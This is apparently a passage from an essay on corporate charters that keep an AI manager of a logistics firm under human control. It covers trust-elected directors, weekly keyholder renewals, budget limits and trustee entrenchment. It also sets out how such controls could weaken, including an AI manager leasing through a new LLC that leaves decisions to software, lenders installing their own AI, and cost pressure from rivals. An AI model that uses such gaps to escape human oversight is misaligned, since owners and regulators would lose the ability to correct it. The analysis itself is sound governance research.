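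Dilution does little to weaken this design. The firm could triple its share count to buy warehouses, and the trust would still elect three directors. Borrowing is riskier, because a lender might demand the right to install its own AI manager after a missed payment. The charter could require the trust's consent to such a condition, but this would make loans more expensive, and a bankruptcy court could still override the requirement. The charter's terms must also cover subsidiaries. Otherwise the AI manager could lease the next warehouse through a new LLC whose operating agreement left every decision to software.

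The arrangement survives any one person's death, since the trustees can fill empty seats and a court can appoint new ones if all of them are gone. Renewing the AI manager's authority takes signatures from two of the three keyholders. If each keyholder is out of reach 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are out of reach about 0.7% of the time. With weekly renewals, the firm would miss one every two or three years, so it needs a grace period of a few days. Requiring all three signatures would cause a missed renewal about one week in seven. Requiring only one would be more reliable, but then one careless or bribed person could keep the AI manager running. Unlike the ownerless newsletter, the firm stops spending if nobody renews the manager's authority.

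If the three directors the trust elected decide that oversight wastes money, they still can't cut the office's budget or raise the spending limits without the trust's consent. The bank will refuse payments above those limits, and the trust can replace the directors. The design is much weaker if the trustees lose interest. They could approve every change, and the keyholders could renew the AI manager's authority each Monday without reading anything. A regulator can make the firm fund an office and follow a procedure, but it can't make the people there take an interest in what they review.

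These safeguards would be hardest to keep if the firm had a faster rival. Suppose the office, the backup system and the trials cost $3 million a year, or 0.75% of revenue. A rival without them could charge 0.75% less. The firm could match that price and still make a $17 million profit, and it would do most of its work just as quickly, since only 600 decisions a year wait for a person. But if the rival could charge 6% less by letting its AI system sign long warehouse leases within minutes, matching that price would cost the firm $24 million a year and leave it with an annual loss of $4 million.

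A law that required the same checks at every large logistics firm could solve that problem, at least within one country, but no charter can. Such a law might also reduce the need for special shares, since Werner found that governments gave up golden shares more readily when regulation protected the same interest.

### Would these rights entrench a few people?

The trustees in this design have no money in the firm and choose their own successors. Investors, customers and the few remaining workers can't vote them out. An obedient AI manager would carry out even the trustees' bad orders. So the better a design secures human control, the more it matters which humans have it. Critics of permanent founder control could fairly say that this design has the same problem with fewer safeguards.

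One response is to keep the trustees' powers narrow. A right to inspect a firm, or to refuse a new AI manager, gives less scope for abuse than a right to set its strategy. But even a narrow power can be abused. The logistics firm takes in about $1.1 million a day, so trustees who could halt it might demand contracts for their friends. The charter could require a court's approval for any halt longer than a week, or let the trust elect two directors instead of three. But every limit on the trustees weakens the design against someone else. If the trust elected only two directors, for example, a hostile majority could run everything the vetoes did not cover.

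It may be better to replace the trustees and keep their office. Trustees could serve a single six-year term, with investors, a court and a regulator each choosing some of them. A shareholder vote like the one Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed for founders could remove trustees without abolishing their powers. Investors might use it to pick trustees who never object, which is a reason to let investors fill only some of the seats. Public appointments are also risky. The US Steel charter, for example, gives vetoes to a president by name.

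Defenders can also say that power would be concentrated anyway. If nobody inside a firm can stop its AI manager, the people who train that system gain influence over every company that uses it. If one developer's model ran 30% of logistics firms, a single update could change how all of them behaved on the same day. Separate groups of trustees could each refuse the update for their own firm. This reply holds only if the groups are separate, so the law would have to limit how many trustee posts one person could hold.

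Arbel and colleagues answer the gradual disempowerment argument by saying that people will still elect governments, which can tax AI-run companies, license them or keep them out of critical sectors. Relying on government is more democratic than relying on five trustees, because voters can remove a government. But a government acts through general rules, often after the harm is done, and it would need people inside these firms to tell it what was going on. That makes the right to information the easiest right in the design to defend. It gives its holders little power over anyone, and courts, regulators and voters could all use what the holders learned.
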